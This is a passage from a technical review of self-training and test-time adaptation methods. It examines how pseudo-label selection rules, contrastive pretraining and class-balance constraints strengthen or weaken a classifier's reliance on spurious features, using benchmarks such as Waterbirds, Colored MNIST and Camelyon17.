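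Diverse unlabelled data can help a model that updates its own labels during training but harm a student trained on a teacher's fixed labels. Chen and colleagues' advice to self-train on large and diverse unlabelled datasets is therefore compatible with Liu and colleagues' analysis. Suppose that 5% of the labelled photographs conflict with the background rule, but half of the unlabelled ones do. The unlabelled data would break the correlation, but the share of conflicting photographs would differ greatly between the two datasets. In the procedure that Liu and colleagues analyse, the teacher's labels stay fixed, so its errors on the minority group become more common as that group grows. Chen and colleagues' model relabels the data at every step, and if it starts well enough, its labels improve along with its weights.

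### Starting from better features

If the starting model affects whether self-training strengthens or removes the shortcut, one remedy is to change that model first. Garg and colleagues did this with *contrastive pretraining*, which uses unlabelled images to train the network to give two altered copies of the same image similar internal representations and to keep those of different images apart. Because this step uses no labels, it does not directly reward features for predicting the source label. The network then learns to classify the labelled source data.

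They compared four procedures on eight datasets with distribution shifts, including photographs of unfamiliar subtypes of animals and objects, satellite images, and a shift from synthetic to real pictures. The self-training method was FixMatch, and all networks started from random weights.

| Procedure | Average target accuracy |
|---|---|
| Training on source labels only | 48.9% |
| Self-training | 57.0% |
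| Contrastive pretraining | 62.4% |
| Contrastive pretraining, then self-training | 67.6% |

Combining contrastive pretraining with self-training worked best on all eight datasets. When the labelled and unlabelled images came from the same distribution, adding self-training to contrastive pretraining raised average accuracy only from 79.3% to 80.1%, so most of the benefit was specific to the shift. The pretraining also had to include target images. When Garg and colleagues pretrained only on source images, self-training afterwards brought average accuracy to about the level of contrastive pretraining alone.

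Garg and colleagues' linear model offers an explanation. The augmentations scale every feature, core or spurious, down by a random amount. Contrastive pretraining favours directions in which examples differ a lot from one another but augmented copies of the same example differ little. If the spurious features vary widely in the target data, random scaling also changes them a lot, so the learned representation gives them less weight relative to the core feature. Garg and colleagues call this "feature amplification", meaning amplification of the core feature.

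The representation still contains the spurious features, because they are stable in the source data, and a classifier trained on source labels still uses them. But the classifier now relies on them little enough that self-training can remove most of the remaining reliance. In the simulation where self-training alone ended near random guessing, self-training after contrastive pretraining reached near-perfect accuracy.

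To see whether real networks followed the same pattern, Garg and colleagues froze each network's features and trained new linear classifiers on them. When trained on target labels, classifiers using contrastively pretrained features scored about 14 points higher than the others, so pretraining had improved the features. Self-training made little difference to this upper limit on accuracy. It mainly improved classifiers trained on source labels, as one would expect if it corrected how the classifier weighted existing features.

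The eight datasets do not record a spurious feature for each image, so these results measure accuracy but not, directly, reliance on a shortcut. The theoretical explanation also assumes that augmentations of the target data disturb the spurious feature more than the core feature, and cropping and flipping may not do this.

Pseudo-labels can also do harm after pretraining. When Garg and colleagues let self-training update all the layers of a deep network in their simplified setting, accuracy could fall more than 10 points below that of contrastive pretraining alone. The network had enough capacity to fit confident but wrong pseudo-labels, and it came to rely more on the spurious features. Augmentation and the other safeguards in methods such as FixMatch helped prevent this.

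## Selecting pseudo-labels by more than raw confidence

If training on the wrong pseudo-labels can strengthen a shortcut, an obvious remedy is to choose pseudo-labels more carefully. This requires a score that ranks the predictions and a threshold on that score, as in selective classification. Researchers have tried to improve both.

### Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

The usual threshold of 0.95 is a convention. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) instead describes an algorithm that takes an acceptable error rate from the user and looks for a threshold that guarantees it with high probability.

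The algorithm needs $m$ labelled examples that the network has not trained on. It sorts them by confidence, tries a threshold, and counts the mistakes $e$ among the $n$ examples that pass. It then finds the error rate $b$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{e} \binom{n}{j}\, b^{j} (1-b)^{n-j} = \frac{\delta}{k}$$

If the true error rate were $b$, the chance of seeing $e$ or fewer mistakes would be $\delta/k$, so $b$ is used as an upper bound on the error rate. If the bound is below the acceptable rate, the algorithm tries a lower threshold to keep more examples; otherwise it tries a higher one. This binary search tests $k = \lceil \log_2 m \rceil$ thresholds, and dividing $\delta$ by $k$ accounts for the repeated tests. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error rate on new examples that pass the chosen threshold is at most $b$.

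For example, with 5,000 labelled examples and $\delta = 0.001$, the search tests 13 thresholds. If 1,000 examples pass one of them and the network labels them all correctly, the bound is 0.94%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a network that was 93.5% accurate. When they asked for an error rate of at most 1%, the network labelled 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. When they asked for at most 5%, it labelled 96.0% and got 4.86% of those wrong. *Learn then Test (2021)* later treated selective classification as one case of a more general method for controlling error rates, also using a binomial bound on the examples that pass the threshold.

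The guarantee holds for any confidence score, although a score that ranks predictions badly may leave the bound far above the rate the user wanted. The guarantee also requires the labelled and new examples to come from the same distribution. Self-training under distribution shift violates this assumption because the labels come from the source data and the threshold applies to the target data.

With enough held-out source examples, the algorithm could certify that a threshold of 2 meets a 1% error limit for the two-feature classifier with the strong shortcut, $z = x_1 + 2x_2$. On the target data, however, the error rate at that threshold is 15.8%.

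Labelled target examples would restore the guarantee, but only on average across both groups. A separate guarantee for the conflicting group would be useless here, because most pseudo-labels in that group are wrong at every confidence threshold.

### Dropout and ensembles

A better score might measure how much a prediction depends on the quirks of one trained network. One such score takes little compute and uses dropout to measure how much a prediction varies between runs. Jones and colleagues found it slightly worse than ordinary confidence on data with spurious features. Geifman and El-Yaniv found that it ranked predictions about as well as ordinary confidence on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but much worse on ImageNet. When each method labelled 60% of the ImageNet photographs, the error rate was 10% with ordinary confidence and more than 20% with dropout.

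Dropout perturbs a single network, so if that network classifies birds by their backgrounds, most of its perturbed versions will too. Separately trained networks in an ensemble learn from the same source data and also tend to pick up the same shortcut. If they do, they will agree that the gull in the bamboo forest is a landbird.

Odonnat, Feofanov and Redko (2024), in *Leveraging Ensemble Diversity for Robust Self-Training*, therefore train the members to differ. Their network has one output layer that supplies the pseudo-labels and five additional linear layers, or *heads*, that only measure confidence. Each head learns to classify the labelled data correctly, while an extra term in the loss rewards the heads for disagreeing on the unlabelled data. If head $m$ gives example $x$ the vector of class probabilities $h_m(x)$, the confidence score for $M$ heads is

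$$s(x) = \frac{1}{M(M-1)} \sum_{m \ne k} h_m(x)^{\top} h_k(x)$$

which Odonnat and colleagues call *T-similarity*. With two classes, two heads that both give 95% to waterbird have a similarity of 0.905. If one gives 95% to waterbird and the other 95% to landbird, the similarity is 0.095, although each head is as confident as before. A prediction thus gets a high score only if heads that were pushed to disagree still agree on it.

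They tested the score on 13 datasets whose labelled examples were unrepresentative. Within each class, an example was more likely to have a label if it lay far out along the direction in which that class varies most. The table shows test accuracy for four of the datasets, with a fixed threshold of 0.8.

| Dataset | No self-training | Self-training with ordinary confidence | Self-training with T-similarity |
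|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 69.5% | 59.5% | 71.4% |
| Phishing | 67.4% | 66.1% | 77.4% |
| Digits | 75.7% | 80.5% | 78.2% |
| DryBean | 64.6% | 65.6% | 61.6% |

T-similarity outperformed ordinary confidence on most of the 13 datasets, and the gains were largest where ordinary self-training did harm. But the results varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 7 to 10 points on Mushrooms. The reward for disagreement seems essential, because without it the five heads were about as badly calibrated as ordinary confidence.

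This kind of sampling bias differs from a broken correlation, and the experiments do not measure reliance on a shortcut. If some heads used the bird and others the background, they would agree mainly on aligned photographs. The selected labels would then be mostly right, but the sample would again contain the spurious correlation. Agreement also does not show whether the bird or the background is the better guide, a question that arises when the heads are treated as rival hypotheses.

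### Adapting a model after deployment

Much of the recent work on selection concerns *test-time adaptation*, in which a deployed model updates itself on the unlabelled data it receives. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classes it as a form of test-time learning concerned mainly with distribution shift. The model typically no longer has access to its source data. It sees each batch of target examples once, labels them, and adjusts its weights before the next batch arrives.

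Most of the methods below change only the network's normalisation layers, which rescale and shift its internal signals. They minimise the entropy of the predictions,

$$H(x) = -\sum_{k} p_k \log p_k$$

which is zero when the model gives one class a probability of 1. With two classes, entropy falls steadily as confidence rises, so an entropy threshold selects exactly the same examples as some confidence threshold.

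*Tent* minimises entropy on every example. *EATA* and *SAR* both discard high-entropy examples. *EATA* gives more weight to the most certain of the rest, and *SAR* searches for network weights around which the entropy stays low, which makes the updates more stable. *MEMO* works on one image at a time, making many altered copies and training the network to give a confident average prediction across them.

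*Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* provides the main measurement of how these methods affect a model with a shortcut. It first divided predictions on the worst group in Waterbirds into quarters by entropy, and the most certain quarter was the least accurate. Heat maps of the network's attention suggested a possible reason, because among extremely confident predictions, the right ones relied mainly on the bird and the wrong ones relied more on the background.

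They then adapted networks to Waterbirds and to a version of Colored MNIST in which colour agrees with the label for 80% of training digits but only 10% of test digits. DeYO, in the last row, is the paper's own method.

| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | Colored MNIST, average | Colored MNIST, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 83.2% | 64.9% | 63.4% | 20.1% |
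| Tent | 83.0% | 54.1% | 57.1% | 9.8% |
| EATA | 82.4% | 52.4% | 60.8% | 18.0% |
| SAR | 82.6% | 53.4% | 58.4% | 12.4% |
| MEMO | 82.3% | 50.5% | 63.8% | 6.2% |
| DeYO | 87.4% | 73.9% | 78.2% | 67.4% |

Tent lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds by only a fifth of a point, but it lowered worst-group accuracy by almost 11 points. EATA and SAR, which select confident examples, did slightly worse in that group than Tent, which uses every example. MEMO did worst, perhaps because its altered copies of each image keep both the bird and the background, so a network can make consistent predictions across the copies by using either.

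These accuracies don't directly measure reliance on the spurious feature. On Waterbirds, some of the decline could come from a drift towards the more common class, since the worst group usually consists of waterbirds, the rarer class. But the same pattern appears on Colored MNIST, and amplification of the shortcut would explain both results.

### How a confident example does harm

The paper also analyses a single update to a linear classifier. Let $v(x)$ be the vector of an example's features and $\hat{y}$ its pseudo-label, $+1$ or $-1$. A step that reduces the entropy of the prediction changes the weights by

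$$\Delta\theta = C\,\hat{y}\,v(x), \qquad C > 0$$

Every feature that supports the pseudo-label gains weight in proportion to its size, whether it is core or spurious. The paper calls the example *harmful* if the update brings the average logits of the two true classes closer together, which happens when

$$\hat{y}\,v(x) \cdot \bigl(\mathbb{E}[v \mid y=+1] - \mathbb{E}[v \mid y=-1]\bigr) < 0$$

The averages are taken over the target data. The condition doesn't include the example's true label, so even a correct pseudo-label can be harmful. Suppose the spurious feature agrees with the label in only 10% of the target data, as colour does in Colored MNIST. In the two-feature example, the difference between the class averages is then $(2, -1.6)$. An example with features $(1, 1.5)$ and the correct pseudo-label $+1$ gives $2 - 2.4 = -0.4$. The update is harmful because it adds more weight to the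 spurious feature than to the core feature, and the spurious feature disagrees with the label in most of the target data.

However, the definition misses some amplification. If the spurious feature is unrelated to the target label, the difference between the classes' average features is $(2, 0)$. An example with features $(0.1, 1)$ and pseudo-label $+1$ then counts as harmless, because it moves the average logits slightly further apart. But the update adds ten times as much weight to the spurious feature as to the core feature. This spreads out the logits within each class, so the classifier can become less accurate even as the average logits move apart.

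### Comparing the model with its earlier self

Another alternative to a fixed threshold is to track how a prediction changes during adaptation. Lee, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization*, found that fixed confidence and entropy thresholds let through most wrong predictions. They also found that entropy minimisation often did not raise the model's confidence in its mistakes. Updates from the many correct examples pushed the model in a common direction, and it became less confident in mistakes that did not fit that direction.

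Their rule therefore keeps an example only if the adapted model is at least as confident in the original label as the original model was. They compared the rule with Tent on CIFAR-10 images, using a sequence of 15 kinds of corruption repeated 50 times without resetting the network. The unadapted network had an error rate of 18.3%. Tent lowered this to 12.6% after one round, but the rate rose to 45.8% after 50. With the new rule, it was 14.1% after 50 rounds. The method also includes a term that keeps predictions spread across classes, so the selection rule may not account for the whole improvement.

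The rule depends on the mistakes being out of step with the majority. A shortcut puts them in step. With the strong shortcut in the two-feature example, 92% of the pseudo-labels follow the spurious feature, including nearly all the wrong ones. Training on them raises the ratio of the weights from 2 to about 4.5. Take two conflicting examples whose true label is $+1$, and rescale the weights to length 1 before and after training:

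| Features | Score before | Score after | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, -1)$ | $-0.45$ | $-0.76$ | Keeps a wrong label |
| $(1.5, -0.5)$ | $+0.22$ | $-0.17$ | Discards a right label |

Here the comparison selects the labels that strengthen the shortcut. A better rule needs outside information about which features should matter.

### DeYO: does the prediction depend on shape?

*DeYO*, short for "Destroy Your Object", supplies that information by altering the image. It cuts a photograph into a grid, usually of 4 by 4 patches, and shuffles them. This breaks up the outline of the bird but leaves the colours and textures of the background recognisable. DeYO then measures how far the probability of the pseudo-label drops between the original image $x$ and the shuffled image $x'$:

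$$\text{PLPD}(x, x') = p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x) - p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x')$$

PLPD stands for pseudo-label probability difference. If the network gives the gull in the bamboo forest a 98% probability of being a landbird, and still gives it 95% when the patches are shuffled, the difference is 0.03. The prediction evidently did not depend on the gull's outline, so DeYO discards the example.

The method keeps an example if its entropy is below one threshold and its PLPD above another. It then minimises entropy on the kept examples, each with the weight

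$$\alpha(x) = e^{H_0 - H(x)} + e^{\text{PLPD}(x, x')}$$

where $H_0$ is a constant. Predictions that are certain and depend strongly on shape therefore have the most influence. Selection requires one more pass through the network for each example that passes the entropy threshold.

DeYO was the only method in the comparison to raise worst-group accuracy on either dataset. On Colored MNIST, it was also the only one whose worst-group accuracy exceeded 50%, the accuracy of random guessing.

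The two-feature example suggests why it works so well. The PLPD threshold was 0.5 on these two datasets. Since no probability exceeds 1, a drop of more than 0.5 leaves the pseudo-label's probability below one half, so the network must change its prediction when the patches are shuffled. If shuffling removes the core feature and leaves the spurious one intact, the prediction can change only if the core feature outweighed the spurious one in the original image. The table applies this rule to the target data, using the classifier with the strong shortcut.

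| Selection rule | Examples kept | Kept labels that are right | Share of kept examples that conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 100% | 57.9% | 50% |
| Confidence of at least 2 | 50% | 84.2% | 16% |
| Prediction changes without the core feature | 8% | 99.9% | 93% |

A confidence threshold favours examples on which the shortcut and the core feature agree. The shape test instead favours examples on which they disagree and the core feature determines the prediction, so its sample is just as skewed, but against the shortcut.

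The example also predicts that the two criteria will work against each other, since a prediction is seldom confident when its features disagree. Adding the confidence threshold of 2 to the shape test would leave fewer than one example in 10,000. The networks in the experiments were far more confident than this classifier, so the conflict was milder, but it was there. On Waterbirds, with DeYO's weighting in every case, the combinations scored as follows:

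| | No shape test | Shape test |
|---|---|---|
| No entropy threshold | 60.0% | 76.0% |
| Entropy threshold | 57.6% | 73.1% |

DeYO did better on Waterbirds without its entropy threshold. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, where backgrounds remain as informative as before, the threshold helped slightly.

The paper also compared the scores as rankings, using the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the error rate averaged over all levels of coverage. A random ranking would give roughly the group's overall error rate, about 35% for the worst Waterbirds group before adaptation. Entropy had an area of 56.3%, which suggests it ranked these predictions worse than chance. PLPD with shuffled patches had an area of 14.8%. Replacing the shuffling with alterations that preserve the object raised the area to 35.6%, close to a random ranking, so the test has to destroy the object to be informative.

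### When shape is the wrong cue

DeYO uses no target labels, but the way it alters images reflects a human judgement that shape matters and that features which survive shuffling do not. The researchers knew this was true of Waterbirds and Colored MNIST.

*Invariance Pair Guidance (2025)* uses a reversed version of a Waterbirds dataset, in which the network has to identify the background and the bird is the spurious feature. A network that relied on the bird's outline would then pass DeYO's test even though it was using the spurious feature. In the two-feature example, if $x_2$ were the core feature and the shuffling still removed $x_1$, the rule would keep the same 8% of examples, but only about 7% of their labels would be right.

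Less extreme failures occur when the right cue is a local detail. A network might correctly recognise a bird by the pattern of its feathers, which can remain intact within a single patch. Shuffling the patches would then hardly change the network's prediction, so DeYO would discard a good example. The paper acknowledges this limitation and adds that nobody can identify every core feature in an image.

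An engineer using this kind of test therefore has to know enough about the task to choose an alteration that destroys the core feature and spares the likely shortcuts. Center occlusion, which covers the middle of the image, worked about as well as shuffling on Waterbirds because the birds are in the middle. For tissue images in which staining varies between hospitals, neither alteration would obviously separate signs of a tumour from the stain.

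### DualTTA and later comparisons

*Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) added a second test. Its method, *DualTTA*, keeps DeYO's patch shuffling and also makes a version of each example with the same content but a different style. It changes the style inside the network by adding random noise to the mean and spread of the signals in each channel of an early layer. These statistics carry information about colour, contrast and texture.

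Let $d_{\text{shape}}$ and $d_{\text{style}}$ be the drops in the pseudo-label's probability after the two alterations. DualTTA sorts the examples into a likely-correct set and a likely-incorrect set:

$$D^{+} = \{x : d_{\text{shape}} > 0.4,\; d_{\text{style}} < 0.7\}, \qquad D^{-} = \{x : d_{\text{shape}} < 0.4,\; d_{\text{style}} > 0.7\}$$

The method ignores the remaining examples and has no entropy threshold. It minimises entropy on $D^{+}$, as DeYO does, and maximises it on $D^{-}$, which makes the network less certain of predictions that depend on style rather than shape. Wrong predictions can therefore help weaken a shortcut, provided that the method identifies them as wrong.

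Nguyen and colleagues reran the earlier methods on the same benchmarks and largely reproduced the pattern. On Waterbirds, their unadapted network had a worst-group accuracy of 62.9%, which Tent, SAR and EATA lowered to between 52% and 55%. DeYO reached 72.0% and DualTTA 72.5%. The gap between DeYO and DualTTA was larger on Colored MNIST, where they reached 65.6% and 68.8%.

They also checked the selected examples against the true labels. On Colored MNIST, EATA adapted on 15.6% of the test examples and had the right label for about two thirds of them. DeYO adapted on 18.8% and had the right label for about 77%. DualTTA used 33.1% and sorted 82% of them correctly, counting a wrong label placed in $D^{-}$ as correctly sorted. So even the methods that test for shape train on many wrong labels.

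The style test mattered more than the shape test on Office-Home and PACS, which contain the same kinds of object in different styles, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. On Office-Home, DeYO's average accuracy was 59.1%, the same as without adaptation and below Tent's 61.1%. DualTTA reached 61.5% with both tests, 61.2% with only the style test and 59.7% with only the shape test. The shape test mattered more on Colored MNIST, where average accuracy was 79.2% with only the shape test, 74.6% with only the style test and 82.1% with both.

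But the style test relies on colour, contrast and texture being superficial. When judging whether fruit is ripe, for example, a correct prediction should change when the colour does, so DualTTA could place it in $D^{-}$ and train the network to be less confident in it.

These tests also don't always beat entropy when the shift leaves the shortcut intact. Nguyen and colleagues tried three networks on heavily corrupted ImageNet photographs. With one network, EATA averaged 45.4% accuracy, DualTTA 41.8% and DeYO 33.8%. DualTTA had the highest average with the other two networks.

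DeYO's results can also vary widely with the random seed. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* ran DeYO with five seeds, adapting to blurred photographs one at a time. Final accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%, even though the runs had nearly equal entropy. The paper instead adapts several copies of the normalisation layers at once and averages their predictions. Averaging alone improved on DeYO by 2.2 points with one network, but independently adapted copies tended to converge on similar solutions. The paper therefore adds penalties that keep the copies different. The most effective penalty discourages them from responding to the same changes in the input.

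That paper also includes Waterbirds and Colored MNIST, but it gives only average accuracy for them. Average accuracy barely changed on Waterbirds when Tent cut worst-group accuracy by almost 11 points.

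## Class-balance constraints

The scores in the previous section are computed for each pseudo-label separately. A *class-balance constraint* forces the whole set of pseudo-labels to follow assumed class proportions, usually an even split or the proportions in the source data. Researchers designed these constraints to stop easy classes from crowding out hard ones. Their effect on a shortcut depends on the target data, and they can strengthen it.

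### How easy classes take over

A single confidence threshold admits examples of some classes more often than others. Suppose two classes are equally common, but 60% of one class's examples reach the threshold and only 10% of the other's. The student then trains on six examples of the easy class for every one of the hard class. It learns to favour the easy class even if every label is correct, and the imbalance can grow in the next round.

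Zou, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation via Class-Balanced Self-Training*, studied this problem in street scenes, where a network assigns a class to every pixel. They point out that vehicles and traffic lights look similar across countries, while buildings and plants vary more, so a network in a new place is more confident about vehicles and traffic lights. The classes a network is most confident about are not necessarily the most common ones. In one of their experiments, plain self-training lowered the score for "road" from 17.2 to 0.2, although road covers a large part of most street scenes.

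In the extreme case, the model collapses and gives every example the same label. Entropy minimisation does not prevent this, because a model that does so with complete certainty has zero entropy. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* compared class proportions before and after a network trained on Camelyon17 tissue images from one hospital was adapted to images from another.

| Target data | Class | True share | Predicted before adaptation | Predicted after |
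|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue, hospital 4 | Normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Tissue, hospital 5 | Normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| ImageNet photographs with heavy fog | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

The skew existed before adaptation began. Entropy minimisation reduced a moderate skew at hospital 4 but turned a severe skew at hospital 5 into collapse. The paper suggests that fog makes many photographs resemble geysers, which would explain the odd class.

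### Per-class thresholds

Zou and colleagues' *class-balanced self-training* replaces the single threshold with one for each class. The method takes all the pixels that the network assigns to class $c$, sorts them by confidence, and sets the threshold $\tau_c$ at the confidence of the pixel a fixed fraction of the way down the list. This fraction is 20% in the first round and rises by five points a round to 50%. The pseudo-label is then

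$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_c \frac{p_c}{\tau_c}, \qquad \text{kept only if } \frac{p_{\hat{y}}}{\tau_{\hat{y}}} > 1$$

Dividing each class probability by that class's threshold can change a pixel's label as well as whether the pixel is selected. If the thresholds are 0.98 for road and 0.45 for bicycle, a pixel with probabilities of 0.50 for road and 0.46 for bicycle has ratios of 0.51 and 1.02. The method labels it a bicycle, although the network gives road the higher probability.

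The clearest comparison used computer-generated scenes from the SYNTHIA dataset as source data and real street photographs from Cityscapes as target data. The score for each class is the overlap between its predicted and true areas, divided by the total area the two cover together. The table shows these scores as percentages for one network, a ResNet-38.

| | Mean of 16 classes | Road | Bus | Motorcycle | Bicycle |
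|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 29.2 | 32.6 | 20.4 | 8.9 | 13.1 |
| Plain self-training | 32.2 | 38.2 | 11.2 | 0.8 | 7.5 |
| Class-balanced self-training | 42.5 | 53.6 | 28.4 | 15.2 | 55.8 |

Plain self-training raised the average but harmed several classes on which the network already scored poorly, and the per-class thresholds reversed that harm. Zou and colleagues also report a gain from 41.5 to 45.2 with scenes from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* as source data. That comparison is less reliable, because their per-class scores for plain self-training average 48.4, not 41.5, and the class-balanced version also gave priority to images containing rare classes. *Class-Balanced Pixel-Level Self-Labeling for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation* (2022) lists scores of up to 49.8 for later methods on SYNTHIA and Cityscapes, against 42.6 for class-balanced self-training.

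The method takes the same fraction of each *predicted* class, so a class that the network predicts ten times as often starts with ten times as many candidates. Despite its name, the method doesn't assume that the classes are equally common.

### Distribution alignment and logit adjustment

Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *ReMixMatch*, correct the proportions directly. Their method, *distribution alignment*, keeps a running average $\tilde{p}$ of the model's class probabilities over the last 128 batches of unlabelled data. If $p$ is the assumed class distribution and $q$ the model's probabilities for one example, the corrected probabilities are

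$$\tilde{q}_k = \frac{q_k\, p_k / \tilde{p}_k}{\sum_j q_j\, p_j / \tilde{p}_j}$$

Suppose a model predicts 85% normal tissue and 15% tumour on average, and the assumed split is even. The correction then raises the tumour probability of an image from 30% to 71%, which changes its pseudo-label from normal to tumour.

Berthelot and colleagues tested alignment by removing it from their full method. On CIFAR-10 with 250 labelled images, the error rate rose from 5.94% to 7.28%, and the predicted class proportions were further from the true ones throughout training. The test favoured alignment because the method estimated $p$ from labelled images from the same distribution as the unlabelled ones.

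*DebiasPL*, which Wang, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes a similar correction to the logits. If $f_k$ is the logit for class $k$ and $\hat{p}_k$ the running average of its predicted probability, the adjusted logit is

$$\tilde{f}_k = f_k - \lambda \log \hat{p}_k$$

The adjustment lowers the logits of classes that the model predicts often. At $\lambda = 1$ it is the same as aligning the predictions to an even split, because subtracting $\log \hat{p}_k$ from a logit divides its probability by $\hat{p}_k$ before softmax normalises it. Smaller values correct only part of the skew. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the tissue image above would have a tumour probability of just over 50%.

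In their work on debiased self-training, Chen and colleagues distinguish bias in the number of pseudo-labels per class from the bias they study, which is the deviation of pseudo-labels from the true labels. A set of pseudo-labels can have the right class proportions and still be wrong for half of the examples.

### Diversity terms

Another approach adds a term to the loss that rewards varied predictions. Berthelot and colleagues trace the idea to a 1992 paper by Bridle and colleagues, which proposed maximising the mutual information between a classifier's inputs and outputs:

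$$I = H\bigl(\mathbb{E}_x[p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)]\bigr) - \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[H(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x))\bigr]$$

Here $H$ is entropy. Maximising $I$ minimises the average entropy of individual predictions, as Tent does, and also maximises the entropy of the average prediction. With two classes, a model that makes every prediction with probability 1 has $I = 0$ if it always predicts the same class, 0.42 if its predictions split 85 to 15, and 0.69, the maximum, if they split evenly.

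*SHOT*, a 2020 method for adapting a network without its source data, combines pseudo-labels with a class-balance term. The term prevents collapse because predicting one class for every example gives the lowest possible score. It also favours an even split regardless of the true class proportions, so Berthelot and colleagues used distribution alignment instead.

### Reweighting by predicted class

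*Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* proposes to leave the predictions alone and change how much each one contributes to training. With $K$ classes, an example with predicted class $\hat{y}$ has the weight

$$\frac{1}{K\,\hat{P}(\hat{y})}$$

where $\hat{P}(\hat{y})$ is the recent share of predictions that went to that class. At hospital 5, where the network initially called 85% of the images normal, an image labelled normal would have a weight of 0.59 and one labelled tumour a weight of 3.33. Each predicted class then has the same total weight in the entropy loss.

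On Camelyon17, a ResNet-50's balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracies on the two classes), averaged over pairs of hospitals, was 87.4% without adaptation, 87.9% with Tent, 92.7% with DeYO and 96.5% with reweighting. With Tent, it fell to about 50%, the level of guessing, on a substantial fraction of hospital pairs, which never happened with reweighting. Reweighting helped less on the paper's three other medical datasets, and on brain scans it made one of the two networks slightly worse.

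The two classes are almost equally common in the Camelyon17 hospitals used in these experiments, so weighting them evenly fits the data. The experiments don't measure whether the networks relied on a spurious feature such as stain colour.

### What balance does to a shortcut

A balance constraint can act against a shortcut only if following the shortcut produces the wrong class proportions. In the two-feature example, with core feature $x_1$ and spurious feature $x_2$, suppose the teacher with the strong shortcut, $z = x_1 + 2x_2$, labels the target data, and a constraint moves its decision boundary until half of the pseudo-labels are $+1$. A student then learns from these labels by least squares. The table shows the ratio of spurious to core weight for this teacher on three kinds of target data, and for a teacher with a weak shortcut on the third kind. In every row, the spurious sign is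 independent of the class.

| Target data | Teacher | Student, no constraint | Student, 50/50 constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes even, spurious sign even | 2.00 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Classes even, spurious sign $+1$ in 90% of examples | 2.00 | 4.16 | 1.16 |
| Class $+1$ in 90% of examples, spurious sign even | 2.00 | 4.14 | 4.40 |
| As in the row above, with a weak-shortcut teacher | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

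When the classes and the spurious sign are both evenly split, a class-balance constraint has no effect, because half of the pseudo-labels are already $+1$ at every confidence threshold.

A class-balance constraint can counter the shortcut when the spurious feature has one sign much more often than the other but the classes are balanced. This would happen in Waterbirds if 90% of the target photographs showed water but only half of the birds were waterbirds. The teacher labels 83.6% of the examples $+1$, and the constraint switches about a third of all labels to $-1$. Most of these switches are correct, so pseudo-label accuracy rises from 57.9% to 80.2%. The student relies on the spurious feature much less than its teacher did, and after a second round with the same constraint, the ratio of spurious to core weight falls to 0.73.

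Zou and colleagues' thresholds would not have this effect. With only two classes, every threshold is above one half, so dividing by the threshold cannot change a label. The method would keep the same fraction of each predicted class, so 83.6% of the kept labels would still be $+1$.

When the classes are uneven, a constraint that assumes an even split favours the shortcut. The strong-shortcut teacher labels 56.3% of the examples $+1$, although the true share is 90%. Forcing the labelled share down to 50% lowers pseudo-label accuracy from 57.9% to 53.6% and makes the student rely slightly more on the spurious feature.

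The harm is greater if the teacher starts with a weak shortcut. Such a teacher labels 92.0% of the examples correctly and, without a constraint, its student would rely less on the spurious feature. To reach an even split, the constraint must assign the label $-1$ to many examples whose true label is $+1$. These are the examples with the lowest scores, and most have a spurious sign of $-1$. Label accuracy falls to 60.0%. After two rounds the ratio has risen from 0.50 to 1.38, so a model that relied mainly on the core feature now relies mainly on the spurious one.

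A diversity term favours the same classifiers. Suppose a perfect classifier and one that follows only the spurious sign are both certain of every prediction. If both features are evenly split, each classifier scores 0.69. If only the spurious sign is uneven, the perfect classifier scores 0.69 and the shortcut 0.33. If only the classes are uneven, the scores are reversed, so maximising the objective would favour the shortcut over the perfect classifier.

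In both uneven situations, one feature is $+1$ in 90% of examples and the other in half of them, and nothing in the unlabelled data shows which is the core feature. The constraint adds the assumption that the label is the evenly split one, so it helps or harms depending on whether that assumption is true. With the correct proportions of 90 to 10, the constraint would have reduced the strong-shortcut student's ratio to 0.81 instead of raising it to 4.40.

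This may also help explain why balancing works well on some real shifts. If a network has learned to use stain colour, and every image from a new hospital has a similar stain, the shortcut will push most predictions towards one class. Requiring an even split between classes conflicts with that shortcut, just as it does when the spurious feature mostly has one sign.

### SENTRY and the evidence on worst groups

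Few experiments measure both balancing and worst-group accuracy. The closest involve *SENTRY* (Prabhu, Khare and colleagues, 2020), a method designed for target data that differ from the source in both appearance and class proportions. SENTRY makes three altered copies of each target image. It minimises the entropy of the prediction if the predicted class stays the same on most copies, and maximises the entropy otherwise. It also uses a diversity term based on the last 256 predictions, and draws target images so that each pseudo-labelled class appears about equally often.

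Balanced sampling accounted for only a small part of the improvement when Prabhu and colleagues adapted a network from clip art to sketches. Accuracy averaged over classes was 68.8% when they minimised entropy on every image, 77.7% when they did so only on consistent images, and 79.5% with the full method. Replacing balanced sampling with random sampling lowered accuracy by 0.9 points with the diversity term in place and by 2.9 points without it. The two forms of balancing therefore have much the same effect.

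*Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* later ran SENTRY on the two standard tests for shortcuts:

| | Average before | Average after | Worst group before | Worst group after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 63.4% | 63.2% | 20.1% | 15.8% |
| Waterbirds | 83.2% | 85.8% | 64.9% | 60.9% |

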